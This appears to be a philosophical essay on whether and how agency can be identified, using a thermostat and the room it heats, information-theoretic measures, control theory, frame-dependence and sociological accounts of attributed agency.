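Once an observer has drawn a boundary, it isn't obvious which side contains the agent. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982), the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville observed that a thermostat controls the heating, but the heating helps determine the temperature, which controls when the thermostat switches. In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), he concluded that "controller" and "controlled" are only roles, and that each part controls the other.

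Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) formalise this symmetry in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent as a rule that maps histories to actions, and an environment as a rule that maps histories to observations, so swapping "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. An agent's plasticity is the amount of information that flows from its observations to its later actions. They prove that this always equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

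By Abel and colleagues' theorem, Alice's influence on Bob in a game of poker is the same quantity as Bob's susceptibility to Alice. The equality is stranger when applied to a thermostat and the room it heats. If the room is equally likely to be at 19 or 21 °C and the thermostat heats only at 19 °C, one temperature reading gives the thermostat 1 bit of plasticity and the room 1 bit of empowerment. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Whenever a thermostat passes this test in a particular room, the room passes too.

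A thermostat may fail a test based on empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions help an observer predict its later readings once the earlier readings are known. A thermostat's readings fully determine its actions, so its empowerment is zero if the observer considers only the policy it actually follows. To find its potential influence, the observer has to consider other policies it might have followed.

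The thermostat's thermometer doesn't break the symmetry between thermostat and room, because the room's temperature responds to the heater just as the switch responds to the temperature. In *Living Control Systems*, the control theorist William Powers (1989) identifies a further requirement, using the example of a worker who has to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows only the actual pressure, so the worker must remember the right reading. An automatic controller must contain a reference signal for the same purpose, and in a thermostat the dial sets it.

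The room contains no such signal, but an observer can find a target for it elsewhere. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows's point that the outside temperature also regulates the room temperature. Heat flows out as long as the room is warmer than the outdoors, so one could call the outdoor temperature the room's goal.

Energy distinguishes the thermostat from the room more clearly, since a weak signal from the thermostat directs a large flow of heat. Glanville thought that earlier cyberneticists had treated control as one-way because they ignored the tiny amount of energy that returns as feedback. But the thermostat itself supplies almost none of the heat, so this distinction holds only if the boundary includes the heater. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a gliding bird, which controls where it goes while using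 the wind's energy and very little of its own.

They don't think statistics can identify the active side either. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it differ for only a split second, and gravity determines most of what follows in both cases. They propose that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings, as the diver does by jumping. A thermostat does something similar when it disconnects the heater, although the room's temperature triggers this.

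Intervention is a better test. Suppose a heater running all the time would keep the room 30 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 8 °C outside, the heater must run 40% of the time to keep the room at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to 5 °C and the thermostat raises the heater's running time to 50%, the room stays at about 20 °C, so the thermostat has cancelled the disturbance.

In the reversed description, the room regulates the share of time the heater runs, and the weather sets the target. Turning the thermostat's dial up to 23 °C is then a disturbance. With the weather still at 8 °C, the room warms to 23 °C and the heater's running time settles at 50%. If the room were as good a regulator as the thermostat, it would bring the running time back to 40%.

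The room does resist to some extent, because the heater would run all the time if something held the room at 20 °C. The two differ mainly in amplification. A thermostat responds to a deviation of half a degree by switching from no heat to full heat, whereas a room needs a large change in heating to alter its temperature much. Powers's example is a motorised gun barrel that feels as rigid as concrete to anyone who pushes it, though an operator can swing it round by turning a knob with two fingers.

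The symmetry between thermostat and room returns when the controller amplifies errors too little. Suppose a weak controller increases the heater's running time by only 3.3 percentage points for each degree of error. When the outdoor temperature falls by 3 degrees, the room cools by 1.5 degrees instead of 3. When someone turns the dial up by 3 degrees, the running time rises by 5 percentage points instead of 10. The controller and the room each cancel half of the change that comes from the other. Intervention therefore distinguishes a good thermostat from its room only by degree.

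### Relative but not arbitrary

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forwards on a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures would be correct. As *Is thermodynamics subjective* (2023) points out, an "observer" in special relativity is a label for a reference frame and has little to do with people.

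*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a similar view of agency. Its measures depend on the variables and time horizons the observer chooses, but it treats these choices as part of specifying the system and compares systems only under matching choices. Similarly, the thermostat's effect of 0.75 on the chance of 20 °C is a fact once the observer has fixed the outcome, the weather and the default.

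The comparison with velocity has a limit. Adding the train's speed converts the walker's speed from one frame to the other, but Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting a verdict about agency. They also say it is unclear how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become a principle for choosing one, so that the best frame would be the one that predicts or explains the most.

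Testing predictions eliminates some frames. If the broken thermostat's output is stuck, opening a window will let the room cool, but a device aiming for 20 °C would add heat. For harder cases, the best frame may depend on the question. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, discusses a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze. He expects a control theorist to see feedback, a cognitive scientist to deny that it is an agent, and a developmental biologist to see goal-directed behaviour. Each view leads to predictions that an experiment could check, such as whether the mould learns from one trial to the next. Hallgren argues that different predictions succeed in different contexts and that none of the frameworks is simply wrong.

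### Whether the engine stays above the thermostat

The difference between two walkers' speeds on a train is the same whether measured relative to the train or to the ground. Perhaps the ranking of the thermostat and the engine likewise stays the same when the boundary or goal changes, even if the verdict on each one doesn't.

The engine still ranks above the thermostat under several reasonable changes of boundary. The search program by itself compares options, and the device on the wall doesn't. If we add the heater to the thermostat and the opening book and clock to the engine, 30 of the engine's 40 moves can still adapt to an updated rule, while the thermostat can't adapt to a reversed heater without rewiring. If we add a person to each, the ranking disappears because both combinations can deliberate. It also disappears under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, since neither machine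 produces its own boundary.

A change in what counts as adaptation can reverse the ranking. Suppose the engine runs on a laptop while a person moves the pieces on a wooden board, and we count only responses to physical events that a system detects for itself. If someone opens a window, the thermostat detects the fall in temperature and turns on the heater. If a child knocks a pawn off the board and nobody updates the program, it keeps calculating from the old position. In this frame, the thermostat is adaptive and the engine isn't. This frame is reasonable for someone deciding which machine to leave unattended. Judging both machines by how well they warm the room would also put the thermostat first, but few people would choose that goal for a chess engine.

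The usual order ranks systems by how they select their actions, and the reversed order ranks them by their contact with the physical world. An observer asking about deliberate control has a reason to prefer ranking by action selection, and that reason comes from the question. Choosing this frame merely because it gives the expected order would be circular.

### Agency as something people attribute

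Some social scientists doubt that there is anything to measure. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things during social interaction, rather than a property located in an individual. The attribution can vary with the observer and the setting. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that it isn't useful to talk of having more or less agency. They also cite the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who would ask when people start treating something as an agent instead of what agency really is.

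The view that agency consists in being treated as an agent goes further than frame-dependence. Under frame-dependence, if two observers agree on a frame but disagree about the thermostat, at least one of them is mistaken. On the stronger view, there may be no fact about which of them is right. Timaite and Castelle point to a study in which some people found chatbots agent-like after talking to them and others didn't. Such results show that attributions vary, but not that they are all equally well founded, since people may have used different frames or made mistakes within the same one.

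Timaite and Castelle adopt an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman with two dimensions. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers how others evaluate the behaviour and what rights and duties they recognise.

A thermostat has at most the first kind of flexibility. A chess engine ranks higher because it also composes a line of play and anticipates replies. But people hold neither machine accountable. If a player secretly uses an engine in a tournament, the organisers disqualify the player. If a thermostat runs up a large bill, the household blames whoever set it, and only that person has to explain why the heating was on. Timaite and Castelle worry that describing AI models as agents could help companies shift blame onto their products.

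Holding people to account depends partly on what they can do. Asking a person for reasons is useful partly because they can consider the answer and act differently next time, whereas complaining to a thermostat doesn't change the temperature it maintains.
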